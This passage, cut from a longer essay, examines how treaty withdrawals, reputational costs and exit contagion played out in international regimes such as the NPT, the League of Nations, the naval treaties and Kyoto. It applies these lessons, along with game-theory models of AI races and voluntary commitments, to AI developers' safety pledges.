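| From wartime artefacts to trade tariffs | +10.0 points | 1.7 points, not statistically significant |

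The less the new treaty had to do with the original violation, the more Americans trusted South Korea, as Downs and Jones would predict. South Koreans, however, expected the violation to damage their country's reputation about equally on artefacts and tariffs. This resembles what the political scientist Shiping Tang called a "cult of reputation", in which leaders worry constantly about how others will judge their past conduct but do not judge others by theirs. If people overestimate the damage, they may press their government to keep promises that it could have broken with fairly little damage to its reputation.

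However, the second comparison had no group that read about a clean record before a tariff treaty. Americans may think that countries keep tariff agreements more often than agreements about prisoners, whatever their record. To check this, the researcher asked people to explain their answers. Many Americans said the subjects were unrelated, which is helpful but weaker evidence than a control group would provide. The experiment also concerned one violation by a junior ally and measured what ordinary citizens believed, so it can't show whether officials would have refused a treaty.

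### The argument that past conduct barely matters

Some scholars think even a reputation confined to one subject has little effect. Daryl Press argues in *Calculating Credibility* that leaders assess a military threat by looking at the opponent's present power and interests, and pay little attention to whether it carried out earlier threats. Mercer is sceptical because he thinks leaders explain each other's behaviour inconsistently, so a state can't rely on gaining a particular reputation by acting in a particular way. For an AI agreement, Press's view would suggest giving more weight to a developer's finances and position in the race than to its record of promises.

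Historical case studies give the sceptics some support. Leaders who faced repeated crises, such as Hitler in the 1930s or the American and British governments during the Berlin crises, seldom discussed their opponents' past behaviour when judging whether those opponents would stand firm. But Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2016), in *What American Credibility Myth?*, object that this is a poor test, because leaders did discuss their opponents' resolve, meaning their willingness to fight or accept losses, and past conduct is one of the main things they could have judged it by.

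Another objection is that studies of crises start too late. A country that looks weak attracts challenges that a country with a stronger reputation would not have faced. During the Falklands War, Argentina's foreign minister cited British conduct from the Suez crisis of 1956 to Rhodesia as evidence that Britain would negotiate rather than fight. Once a crisis begins, troop movements and diplomacy provide newer evidence, so the old record matters less. Research on AI agreements could have the same problem. If governments never invite a distrusted developer to negotiate, a study of failed negotiations won't count the agreement that the developer lost.

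Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo examined a broad range of historical disputes and found that countries that gave in to their opponents were twice as likely to face another challenge. The same opponent was especially likely to challenge them again, but other countries also became more likely to do so. This is good evidence against the view that past conduct hardly matters. However, it concerns resolve, and a state can be resolute in a fight while routinely ignoring its treaties.

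Research on alliances deals more directly with promise-keeping. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite studies finding that countries that honour their alliances attract more partners and get better terms. In a 2012 article on alliance formation, Mark Crescenzi and three colleagues add that a state judges a possible ally by how that ally treated countries similar to the state itself. If they are right, a mid-sized developer should care more about how a rival treated other mid-sized developers than about how it treated the US government.

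### What happened after states left treaties

Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, tested whether states that leave treaties lose later cooperation. For the working-paper version, Schmidt compiled records of ratifications and withdrawals for 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010. These included 572 cases in which a state withdrew on its own while other members stayed bound. Schmidt focused on the 222 that were the first such withdrawal from their treaty, because one withdrawal makes others more likely and their effects would be hard to separate.

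Schmidt counted how many treaties each other country ratified per year, including only treaties the leaver had already joined. Schmidt then compared how this number changed among members of the abandoned treaty and among non-members, a method called difference-in-differences. In Schmidt's simplified illustration, ratifications per country fall from 1.5 to 0.5 among members and from 1 to 0.5 among non-members. Subtracting the non-members' drop of 0.5 from the members' drop of 1 removes any general decline in treaty-making that affects both groups, leaving an estimated effect of half a treaty fewer per member.

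The comparison is fair only if members and non-members would have followed similar trends without the exit. Schmidt therefore matched members with non-members that had similar power, levels of democracy, and trade and treaty ties with the country that left over the previous four years. Schmidt also repeated the comparison as if each exit had happened two years earlier, and found that members had not already begun to pull back relative to non-members. This makes it less likely that worsening relations caused both the exit and the later drop.

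After a state left a treaty, the treaty's other members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with it over the next seven years, relative to non-members. The estimated drop ranged from 5.3% one year after the exit to 9.8% four years after. An average treaty had about 25 members, and together they would have been expected to make 368 such ratifications in seven years, so the effect amounts to 29 fewer. Non-members did not significantly change their behaviour.

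The published article's abstract repeats the 7.9% figure from *Damaged Relations*. Schmidt gives it as 7–8% in a summary for the journal and confirms that non-members showed no significant effect. The counts of 2,579 treaties and 222 exits come from the working paper.

When a state left a security or economic treaty, the other members also ratified fewer human rights and environmental agreements with it. Leaving a human rights or environmental treaty had a much weaker effect, if any, on security and economic agreements, and there were signs that this effect had begun before the exit. Schmidt's explanation is that leaving a trade or security agreement directly hurts particular partners, while the harm from leaving an environmental treaty is spread widely.

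That pattern fits Downs and Jones's view that breaches of trade and security agreements have the broadest consequences, but the evidence on security is limited because only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, compared with 121 from economic ones. The effects across subjects also shrank when Schmidt removed treaties that covered both groups of subjects.

Schmidt thinks the non-members' indifference is a serious problem for ordinary reputation theory. A treaty withdrawal is public, so both members and non-members can learn that the leaver may abandon its commitments. If only members react, their reaction probably depends on the leaver having broken a commitment to them. Schmidt calls this an experiential theory of cooperation. Schmidt disagrees with Crescenzi and his colleagues about how much states learn from what happens to others. The matching gave their theory a reasonably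 fair test, because it compared members with non-members that had similar ties to the leaver.

France's withdrawal from NATO's status of forces agreement, which governed allied troops stationed abroad, illustrates the difference. President de Gaulle had promised for years to loosen France's ties to NATO, so the decision in 1966 surprised few people. NATO officials were furious anyway, and senior American and West German officials pushed for tougher terms in later negotiations to punish France. The Soviet ambassador said his country would be happy to sign an alliance or non-aggression treaty with France. NATO members' ratifications of agreements with France fell relative to those of non-members, but returned to their earlier level by 1972, two years after de Gaulle's death. The effect lasted longer in Schmidt's wider data.

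The study measures something narrower than a general loss of trust. Nearly all the exits were lawful, since the timing complied with the treaty's own withdrawal clause in all but two of the 222 cases. A secret breach might alarm non-members much more. The study also counts ratifications, which show whether states joined the same treaties but not whether they first demanded inspections or other concessions.

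Some consequences of a broken commitment may fall entirely outside treaties. Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, argues that when a state violates a security commitment, others may form alliances against it, build up their own arms or refuse informal help such as military bases. He disputes Guzman's view that the loss of bargaining power is too small to affect decisions about war and arms. Blandford argues that the violation can matter more than the weapons themselves, because it crosses a line that everyone had recognised in advance and so helps them coordinate a response. If an AI developer broke a safety promise, the equivalent response could be that rivals speed up their own work.

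### Whose reputation is at stake

The people who make a state's decisions may not care if breaking its promises damages its reputation. In *Unpacking the State's Reputation*, Brewster (2009) asks how far governments consider costs that fall on the state as a whole. A government near the end of its term may get all the benefit of breaking a treaty, while its successor bears most of the loss of trust. The threat of a damaged reputation is weaker still if a new government can repair it quickly. Guzman has argued elsewhere that how far a new regime can escape the old record depends heavily on the circumstances.

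In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth propose that a reputation attaches most strongly to whoever has the most influence over the decision. If so, leaders' own records should matter most when they face few restraints. Their two survey experiments, one abstract and one about the United States and Iran, found large reputations for countries and moderate ones for leaders.

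Changing leaders doesn't seem to restore a country's reputation. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that the effects of backing down persisted under a new leader, and in Schmidt's data, countries lost about as much cooperation after an exit whether or not they changed leaders. France's recovery after de Gaulle may have been unusual. Observers apparently believe that the breach was partly caused by something more permanent than one leader's preferences, such as the country's interests or institutions.

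The same reasoning can apply to companies, though these experiments and treaty data concern states. If a founder controls a developer's board, partners should treat a broken promise as evidence about the founder, and still consider it if the founder moves to another company. If the company would have broken the promise under any chief executive because its investors needed the revenue, replacing the chief executive should restore little trust. A new chief executive's assurances would be more persuasive if whatever caused the breach had also changed, for example if an outside evaluator could now stop a release.

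A reputation for keeping promises is different from a reputation for behaving well. Brewster notes that people can think poorly of a state for refusing new obligations, such as those in the Kyoto Protocol, even if it has an excellent record of meeting the ones it accepted. Similarly, an AI developer that signs nothing will never break a joint pledge, but its clean record gives a prospective partner almost no evidence of how it would behave after signing. A developer that has kept several difficult promises and broken one provides much more evidence.

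## How one departure changes whether others stay

When a company leaves a safety agreement, its former partners must decide whether to keep their own promises and how far to trust the company in future. They may leave too because staying now puts them at a greater disadvantage, because they expect others to leave soon, or because leaving has become easier to justify internally.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, note that as members withdraw from an international organisation, those that remain may gain less and pay more. For AI developers that stay, the extra cost would mostly come from losing customers to the developer that left, especially if it is a close rival.

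When a member blames its departure on rising costs, the other members' promises also become less credible, much as they do when a member excuses a breach. A member whose own costs haven't changed may then leave because it expects to be one of the last still keeping its promise.

The first company to leave usually takes most of the criticism, and later ones can tell their boards, staff and regulators that competitors have already gone. Voters also learn from other countries' exits, but they may learn that leaving goes badly. It is difficult to tell whether one departure led to another when the same political pressure affects every member, as it did when several large American banks left a climate alliance within weeks of one another.

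### When one exit empties a regime

In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter and the economist Thomas Schelling each published work on situations in which people act only if enough others do. Their reasoning shows how the same departure can have very different effects on two regimes that look almost identical.

Suppose ten developers, numbered 0 to 9, have all joined a pledge. Each stays only while the number of other members is at least its own number. Developer 0 would stay even if it were the only member, and developer 9 needs all nine others to stay. Each developer currently has nine fellow members, so none leaves.

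Now developer 0 leaves, perhaps because a company with no interest in the pledge has bought it. Each of the nine remaining members sees only eight others, so developer 9 leaves. The rest then see seven others, so developer 8 leaves. This continues until developer 1 is alone, and it leaves too.

Suppose instead that developer 9 had needed only eight others. After developer 0 left, each remaining member would see eight others, so nobody else would leave.

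An outsider would struggle to tell these regimes apart beforehand, because both have ten members with perfect records and their average thresholds are 4.5 and 4.4. The second regime survives one exit but could still collapse after another. If developer 1 also left, each remaining member would see only seven others, so the two that need eight would leave, and the rest would follow.

The damage depends on who leaves first. The table uses the original thresholds of 0 to 9.

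| First developer to leave | Members left at the end |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 9 |

If the most reluctant member leaves, no one else follows, because no other member needed all ten to stay. Losing the most committed member does the most damage, because the others could have counted on it whatever happened. If the same is true of AI companies, the signatories of a pledge should worry more about losing the developer most committed to it than about losing a reluctant one of similar size.

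Real members may care more about who stays than about how many do. Kaplow recounts in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* that the UN secretary-general asked governments in 1962 under what conditions they would give up the right to develop nuclear weapons. Most of the 62 that replied said they would give it up only if their neighbours did the same. Members may also misstate what would make them leave. A developer that threatens to leave as soon as any rival does may discourage its rivals from leaving, even if it is bluffing.

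### Why a stable coalition may be small

In the threshold example, each exit makes the remaining members less willing to stay. The economist Scott Barrett showed how an exit can instead give them a stronger reason to stay. He studied self-enforcing environmental treaties, which members keep without any outside authority to punish them.

In the simplest, linear version, restraint costs a party c and gives a benefit b to every party, including itself. Since c is larger than b, nobody holds back alone. If k parties form a coalition and all hold back, each member receives

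kb − c.

The members hold back only if this is at least zero, so k must be at least c/b. A member will leave if the others would carry on without it, because it then gains c and loses only b. It will stay if the others would stop, because leaving would then get it nothing. The coalition is therefore stable only when its size is the smallest whole number at or above c/b, which is just large enough to be worthwhile.

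With c = 3.5 and b = 1, c/b is 3.5, so the stable coalition has four members.

| Members holding back | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0, because the other three stop |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4, because the other four continue |
| 6 | 2.5 | 6 | 5, because the other five continue |

If any one of the four members leaves, the other three would each receive 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 by continuing, so they stop. Their threat to stop is believable because stopping is in their own interest, which is often untrue of punishments in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Outsiders free-ride. Each receives 4, compared with 0.5 for a member, and would receive only 1.5 by joining.

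If there are ten parties in all, the stable coalition of four produces a total payoff of 26. Restraint by all ten would produce 65 but would not last. A coalition of six would probably lose two members and then stop shrinking, because each of the remaining four would know that the agreement depended on its staying. Some early exits may therefore show that a coalition was too large to last, not that it is about to collapse. But if one of the final four leaves anyway, perhaps after a change of government, all restraint ends.

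A higher cost can make the coalition larger. If c rises to 9.5, all ten parties join, but each gains only 0.5, for a total payoff of 5. Full membership can thus be a sign that an agreement achieves little, much as Downs and colleagues argued about high compliance.

The linear form assumes that all parties are alike and that each one's restraint adds the same benefit. Research on safer training methods might roughly fit this assumption, since every developer's contribution helps a little. The Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model probably doesn't fit, because the first few developers to hold back would achieve little if one rival released such a model.

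### What happened when states left organisations

When one country leaves an international organisation, others seldom follow. In a later policy brief, *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organisations. They conclude that most involved one state with its own complaint about one organisation. Many apparent waves consisted of a single country leaving several bodies. Canada, for example, left organisations for tourism, tropical timber and international exhibitions after an austerity budget in the early 2010s.

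The departure of a powerful state is the main exception. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight other states followed: Lithuania that year, then New Zealand, France, Portugal, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Slovakia by 2017. The slow pace is a reason to doubt that they panicked over one another's reliability. They may have disliked paying more after Britain left, or found leaving easier to defend once Britain had done so.

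Countries that leave an agreement one after another may also have shared a complaint from the start. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas give the example of several countries that left the International Whaling Commission at different times after it agreed to a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982. The members were reacting to the same rule and didn't need a leader to follow, though their exits were close enough to look connected. Departure dates alone can't show whether countries imitated one another or shared a grievance. It would help to know whether the later leavers had complained before the first exit, and whether they would have stayed if the first country had.

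The two researchers' paper on the death of organisations lists contagion among the main drivers of withdrawal, though they also consider contagion unusual. Both can be true because withdrawals are rare. If one member in 200 normally leaves each year, and a powerful state's exit triples that rate, 197 of the 200 will still stay.

In that paper, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also tested whether withdrawals cause organisations to end. Of the 532 organisations they followed from 1909 to 2014, 136 dissolved, stopped meeting or fell below three members. Neither a withdrawal by any state nor the number of states that left had a statistically significant effect on the risk of an organisation ending in one of these ways in the following year.

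The margin of error for the effect of a withdrawal by any member runs from a reduction of about 60% in an organisation's risk of death to a sixfold increase, so a large effect remains possible. The withdrawal of a founding member raised the estimated risk about fivefold, which the researchers attribute to lost leadership and legitimacy. But only about 7% of the deaths, or roughly ten organisations, followed any withdrawal, so a few cases could have produced the founder result.

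Losing an economically powerful member appeared to help organisations survive. The researchers suggest that the remaining members sometimes reformed the organisation or became more united. The estimated effect is so large that it implies almost no chance of an organisation dissolving, probably because none in the data did so in the year after such an exit. This is not enough to conclude that losing a powerful member is usually good for an agreement. An organisation can also formally exist after its members have stopped taking its rules seriously.

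Departures are also often temporary. States that withdrew later returned in about 40% of cases in the researchers' 2024 count and about half in their 2026 count. A member that expects a departing state to return has less reason to follow it. Threats to leave are even weaker evidence, since by some calculations states carry out only about one in ten.

### Cheating on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty

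Breaches can spread even when nobody formally leaves. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968, and most of its members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Kaplow tested whether members became more likely to break this promise when others did. The theory is a version of the threshold example in which states can't see exactly who is complying, so they estimate compliance from the treaty's recent record.

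Kaplow examined each NPT member in each year from 1968 to 2010, except the five countries that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. A member counted as a violator if it had a nuclear weapons programme, whether or not any official body had found it in breach. Kaplow measured the treaty's record as the change in the number of violators over the previous three years. The analysis also accounted for wealth, access to nuclear technology, recent wars, rivals with weapons programmes and alliances with nuclear powers.

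Each additional violator in the three-year trend roughly doubled the odds that a member would have a weapons programme. Most members' odds were so low that doubling them made little practical difference. For a member with the typical traits of a violator, a change from a slightly improving record to a slightly worsening one raised the probability by about 25 percentage points. An overall compliance rate can hide this danger because it mostly reflects members that did not want to cheat.

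The record also mattered more when inspections were stronger. If fewer than about a quarter of members had accepted robust inspections, the treaty's record had no significant effect. When inspections are weak, a lack of known violations could mean that members are complying or that violations are going undetected. Stronger inspections make a good record more reassuring and a bad one more alarming. A government that finds a breach it can't reverse may therefore be tempted to keep quiet about it so that others don't lose confidence.

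Kaplow's count of violators seems to include the state whose behaviour Kaplow is trying to explain. A new programme would then raise the count in the same year, creating a correlation even if no state responded to any other. However, the result remained statistically significant when Kaplow counted only violations outside each state's own region. This test excludes the state's own programme and makes it less likely that states were simply arming against a dangerous neighbour.

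Kaplow also compared members with non-members. Members were about 10 points less likely than non-members to seek weapons when the record was improving, but more than 25 points more likely when it was worsening. Kaplow takes this as evidence that the treaty's credibility matters, since a direct threat should affect both groups. But the non-members included India, Pakistan and Israel, which may have wanted weapons whatever happened to the treaty. Worldwide changes, such as the end of the Cold War, could also have affected both the record and members' decisions. Kaplow's book chapter *Compliance* (2022) develops the argument further, reporting statistical support for it and tracing it in Japan's nuclear debates.

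Japan's choices show why a country need not abandon restraint when others do. After China tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, Japanese officials warned the United States that further tests by India or others could prompt Japan to seek its own weapons. India tested a device in 1974, but Japan ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty two years later because it had concluded that American nuclear protection served it better than its own weapons would. An AI developer might similarly stay in a weakening agreement if a customer, an insurer or a government gave it a separate reason to stay.

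### When the remaining members close ranks

Some departures have strengthened the public commitment of those who stayed. When the United States announced its first exit from the Paris climate agreement in 2017, the chair of the group of least developed countries called it an act of "betrayal". But other parties reaffirmed their commitments, and none had left by the time the United States returned in 2021. Schmidt argues that members who defend a treaty in public become more attached to it because they have promised again, in front of their own media, to uphold it.

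The Paris agreement's design probably helped. Each country sets its own target, so many could keep their pledges without depending heavily on American action. In the earlier example's terms, they had low thresholds. Paris is therefore good evidence that a flexible agreement can keep its members after a powerful state leaves, but weaker evidence that a demanding one can.

It is much easier to state support for an agreement than to keep following its limits. After the United States left the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, the other parties confirmed their commitment to it, but Iran's president claimed that the American exit had destroyed mutual trust. An observer should check whether members are still complying months later, when attention has faded.

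The remaining members can influence what others learn from an exit. Offering a departing state generous terms makes leaving look attractive. Britain's long and difficult departure from the European Union seems to have had the opposite effect, as support for European integration rose in other member states. Deterring exits would be much harder in a regime like Barrett's, where outsiders enjoy most of the benefits, because members have little to withhold from a state that leaves.

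The remaining members can also find it easier to unite when the country that left was the main obstacle to agreement. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the American departure from the World Health Organization may have helped the remaining members agree on a pandemic treaty that the United States would have resisted. They acknowledge that the treaty covers less of the world as a result. Such a gap in an AI agreement would be a serious loss if the absent country were home to most frontier developers.

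### Two models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI. It assumes that this AI would be so powerful that each team would skimp on safety to finish first. The paper concludes that additional teams and greater enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, it also concludes that the danger increases when teams know more about one another.

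An invented example shows how these results can arise. Each of n teams has a skill level between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and no team knows any team's level, including its own. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins, and the chance that its AI causes a disaster is 1 − s. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e measures enmity.

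Suppose that all the teams have chosen the same s, and one considers raising its own by a tiny amount h. It wins with probability 1/n, so making that win safer is worth h/n. But its chance of winning falls by h, and losing to a rival costs it s − (1 − e)s = es. The gain and the loss balance when 1/n = es, so the teams settle on

s = 1/(ne),

or on full safety if this is more than 1.

| Racing teams | Enmity (e) | Safety level each chooses | Chance of disaster |
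|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 33% |

This example has no agreement that a team could leave, but a developer that abandoned a pledge to hold back would in effect add a team to the race. If the race grew from two teams to three, the original two would cut their safety levels from 0.50 to 0.33. If skill levels instead ranged from 0 to 2, skill would matter more, and the safety levels in the table would double, up to a maximum of 1.

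When two teams with e = 1 can see each other's skill, the more skilled team can't choose a safety level higher than its lead, because its rival could then take more risk and overtake it. The average lead between two random skill levels is 1/3, so average safety falls from 0.50 to 0.33. This need not count against verification, because knowing how capable a rival is differs from knowing whether it is keeping its promises. A published test report could reveal both, so under an agreement an inspector might confirm that a developer ran the tests without disclosing how capable the model is.

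The pessimistic results depend heavily on how much better it is to finish first. If developers in second and third place can still build profitable businesses, and don't much mind who wins, e is small and there is less pressure to cut safety. The teams also can't make binding promises, an assumption the other model changes.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pairs of developers that repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe work. Safe work costs more and takes longer. The first developer to finish wins a large prize, but one that worked unsafely may suffer a disaster and lose all its gains. Developers tend to copy the most successful strategy.

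In one of the main examples, unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work. Two unsafe developers therefore do better on average than two safe ones only if the risk of disaster is below about 33%, since 1.5 times their chance of avoiding disaster must be greater than 1. But unsafe work still spreads at any risk below about 78%, because an unsafe developer can beat a safe rival to the whole prize.

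| Risk of disaster from unsafe work | What developers end up doing | What is best for the developers together |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe work | Unsafe work |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe work | Safe work |
| Above 78% | Safe work | Safe work |

Punishing all unsafe work would help in the middle row, but it could also suppress fast work in the top row, where it is beneficial under the model's assumptions. A regulator would need to know the risk in advance to avoid this. Han and colleagues instead let developers choose whether to promise each other to work safely. Only a developer that breaks its promise faces a penalty, which slows its progress. Either its partner or an outside institution can impose the penalty, but a partner that does so also slows itself down.

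Han and colleagues found that this arrangement made development significantly safer in the middle row than punishment alone, without over-regulating in the top row. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes the same advantage over unconditional penalties. The arrangement works partly because most of the cautious developers in the model are safe only with partners that have made the promise, so a developer that refuses to promise faces an unsafe competitor. The researchers report similar safety results when these cautious developers stay safe whether or not their partners have promised.

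This result depends on the penalties, so it offers little support for pledges that carry none, such as those made at Seoul. The model also assumes that a developer's partner or an institution can detect unsafe work and slow the offender down. Real companies have few lawful ways to slow a rival, and an outside institution would need the power to do so.

The model's measure of what is best for society also leaves out harm to the public, because a disaster destroys only the gains of the developer that took the risk. If disasters hurt other people too, unsafe work would be worthwhile for society over a much smaller range of risks, or none at all, and the case for penalising developers that never made a promise would be stronger. Under Han and colleagues' arrangement, such developers face no penalty however dangerous their work is.

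## International regimes that members left openly

Most treaties have a clause that lets a state withdraw after giving notice. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) argues that these clauses, which lawyers long treated as standard wording, work like insurance. A government can't be sure that an agreement will bring the benefits it expects, but if it can leave when they fail to appear, it can accept stricter rules than it would accept permanently.

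Members can also use an easy exit to press for better terms. At the end of the talks that created the World Trade Organization, the United States and the European Communities withdrew from the old trade agreement, which gave developing countries special benefits, and joined the new one. Developing countries then had to accept a broad package of rules that favoured American and European interests.

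Making exit unlawful doesn't reliably keep members in. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, although the UN Charter has no withdrawal clause, and the Soviet Union and eight of its allies similarly left the World Health Organization. Helfer notes that such states usually returned within a few years. The organisations then agreed to describe the absence as a pause in participation, and the returning states often paid part of their missed dues.

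Negotiators argue over how hard it should be to leave. A strict withdrawal clause discourages uncommitted states from joining, while a lenient one lets members leave lawfully when they would otherwise break the rules repeatedly. The four regimes below set quite different terms.

| Regime | Notice required | Special condition |
|---|---|---|
| League of Nations | Two years | The departing state had to have met its obligations |
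| Washington Naval Treaty | Two years, ending no earlier than 31 December 1936 | One member's notice ended the treaty for everyone |
| Kyoto Protocol | One year | No notice in the first three years after the protocol took effect |
| Landmine treaty | Six months | A state at war when its notice runs out stays bound until the war ends |

### The League of Nations

The League of Nations began work in 1920. Its members promised to protect one another's territory against aggression and to immediately cut off trade and finance with any member that went to war in breach of the League's rules. President Woodrow Wilson had championed the League, but the US Senate refused to approve the treaty, so the United States, then the world's largest economy, never joined.

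Japanese troops seized Manchuria, in north-eastern China, in September 1931. The League sent a commission of inquiry, and in February 1933 its members voted 42 to 1 to adopt a report that rejected Japan's claim of self-defence. Japan gave notice the following month that it would leave. The other members refused to recognise the state Japan had set up in Manchuria, but they imposed no sanctions. Germany gave notice in October 1933, complaining that other powers would not let it arm on equal terms. Hitler's government may have noticed how little Japan had suffered, but it wanted to rearm anyway, so it is hard to say that Japan's exit caused Germany's.

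The League's membership peaked at 58 in late 1934, after Japan and Germany had given notice that they would leave. Both still counted as members because their two-year notice periods had not run out, and the Soviet Union had just joined. The League's size was therefore a misleading sign of its health.

Italy was still a League member when it invaded Abyssinia (now Ethiopia) in October 1935. This time about fifty states agreed to sanctions. They stopped lending to Italy, selling it arms and buying its goods, but they kept selling it the oil its army depended on. A League committee estimated in early 1936 that an oil embargo by every supplier would take effect within three and a half months. It said an embargo by League members alone would work only if the United States kept its exports to Italy at their earlier level. The American government had asked companies to show restraint but had not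 forced them to, and their oil shipments to Italy had risen.

America's absence from the League therefore did real damage, because it gave hesitant members good reason to think their sacrifice would be wasted. But Britain and France were also reluctant to confront Italy, and might have held back even if the United States had been a member. They wanted Italy's help against Germany, and in December 1935 their foreign ministers secretly agreed to offer Mussolini a large part of Abyssinia. Italy completed its conquest in May 1936, and the League lifted its sanctions in July.

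Italy left the League of Nations in December 1937. Helfer relays an account in which Germany, Italy and Japan avoided even mild sanctions by leaving. The dates don't fit this account, since Italy stayed throughout the sanctions against it and left 17 months after they ended, and the League imposed none on Japan while Japan was a member.

The remaining members' reaction to the failure over Abyssinia did the League more harm than Italy's exit. Guatemala, Nicaragua and Honduras gave notice in mid-1936. That July, seven smaller European states, including Sweden, Switzerland and the Netherlands, declared that they no longer felt fully bound to impose sanctions, and others later took a similar position. These states remained members but withdrew from the League's most important promise. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, only 23 members were left when the League dissolved in April 1946.

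The departures of Japan, Germany and Italy were mostly signs that the League had already failed. Each had decided on conquest or rearmament, and the other members had shown, or would soon show, that they wouldn't risk much to stop it. Helfer reports that the League's many withdrawals were part of the reason the UN Charter has no exit clause. If the League's main problem was weak enforcement, leaving out an exit clause did little to solve it.

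### The naval limits of Washington and London

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy promised to limit their battleships and largely stop building new ones for ten years. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships, and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. A treaty signed in London in 1930 extended the pause to the end of 1936 and also limited the smaller warships of the American, British and Japanese navies.

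Many Japanese naval officers resented Japan's lower limit. In talks in 1934, Japan asked for a single ceiling for all the main navies, and the Americans and British refused. That December, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. Under the treaty's exit clause, this notice released every other member as well. The limits ended for all five on 31 December 1936, and Britain began work on two new battleships the next day.

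The United States, Britain and France tried to keep some limits without Japan. In March 1936, they signed a new treaty that dropped the limits on total tonnage but restricted the size of each ship and its guns. It included escape clauses in case Japan did not join. Under one of them, the 14-inch limit on the calibre of battleship guns would rise to 16 inches if Japan or Italy had not accepted it by April 1937. Japan declined, and the United States put 16-inch guns on its next battleships. Britain, which had already ordered its guns, kept to 14 inches.

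In early 1938, the three countries asked Japan whether it was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons. Japan refused to answer, and they raised their own limit to 45,000. Japan had already started building the *Yamato*, which would weigh more than 60,000 tons. The escape clauses had let the three countries raise their limits gradually, but without inspections they could not tell how far to raise them. The US Congress approved expanding the fleet by about 20% in 1938 and, after the fall of France in 1940, by about a further 70%.

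Japan's departure contributed more directly to the naval treaty's collapse than the exits from the League did to the League's. Each navy had accepted its limit because the others accepted theirs, and neither the Americans nor the British would have stayed within the old totals while Japan built freely. In the threshold model, these two members would stay only if Japan did. The treaty's exit clause reflected this dependence by releasing every member once one left.

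Even so, Japan decided to compete before it left the treaty. In 1934, Japanese designers began work on the ships that became the *Yamato* class. That March, Congress authorised the US Navy to build up to its treaty limits, which it had not yet reached. If Japan had stayed, it would probably have had to choose between its plans and the treaty within a year or two.

The regime also lasted for its full agreed term and prevented most of the battleship building that its members had planned in 1921, so calling it a failure is a bit harsh. The notice period gave Japan's rivals two years' warning, which they would not have had if Japan had built oversized battleships in secret. Two years was reasonable when a battleship took four or five years to build, but it would be far too long for AI companies, which can train and release several models in that time.

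### The Kyoto Protocol

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, developed countries promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by an average of about 5% from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. The United States agreed to a 7% cut. But months before the protocol existed, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that set limits for developed countries but not for developing ones. In March 2001, President George W. Bush announced that his government would not ratify the protocol. Other governments could reasonably have foreseen this, although the American negotiators had agreed to the text.

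The United States' refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol nearly stopped it from taking effect. The protocol needed ratification by countries that together produced at least 55% of the developed world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, and the United States accounted for about 36%. Without the United States, Russia could block the agreement by itself, because it accounted for about 17% and the other developed countries for only about 47%.

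The others went ahead, but they had to make concessions. In 2001, they let Japan, Canada and Russia count generous amounts of carbon absorbed by forests towards their targets. In 2004, the European Union settled its terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin promised to speed up ratification. The protocol took effect in February 2005. A member that becomes essential after someone else leaves can demand concessions, even if it has little interest in leaving.

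The American refusal also made compliance cheaper for some of the countries that stayed. Countries could meet their targets partly by buying emission credits from one another. The United States would have been the largest buyer, so its absence reduced demand and lowered the price of credits. The lower price would have helped Canada too if it had chosen to use credits.

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002 under a Liberal government, committing to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level. By 2009 they were about 17% above that level. On 12 December 2011 the environment minister of a Conservative government announced that Canada would withdraw. He said staying would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars, and that Kyoto could not work without the two largest emitters, since the United States had never ratified it and China had no target.

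Melnick and Smith (2025), in *Shaming Paris*, model how such changes of government can shape a climate promise. One party sets a national target before an election, and whoever wins has to decide whether to meet it. A party that cares about the climate may choose an ambitious target to constrain its opponents if they win. A party that cares only about winning may do the same, because it would miss the target while its greener rival would try to meet it, and voters may not want to pay for that. The model is about the later Paris agreement, in which countries suffer only public criticism for missing a target, so it can't show why Canada ratified Kyoto. But it does give a good reason to ask, before trusting a promise, who will have to carry it out.

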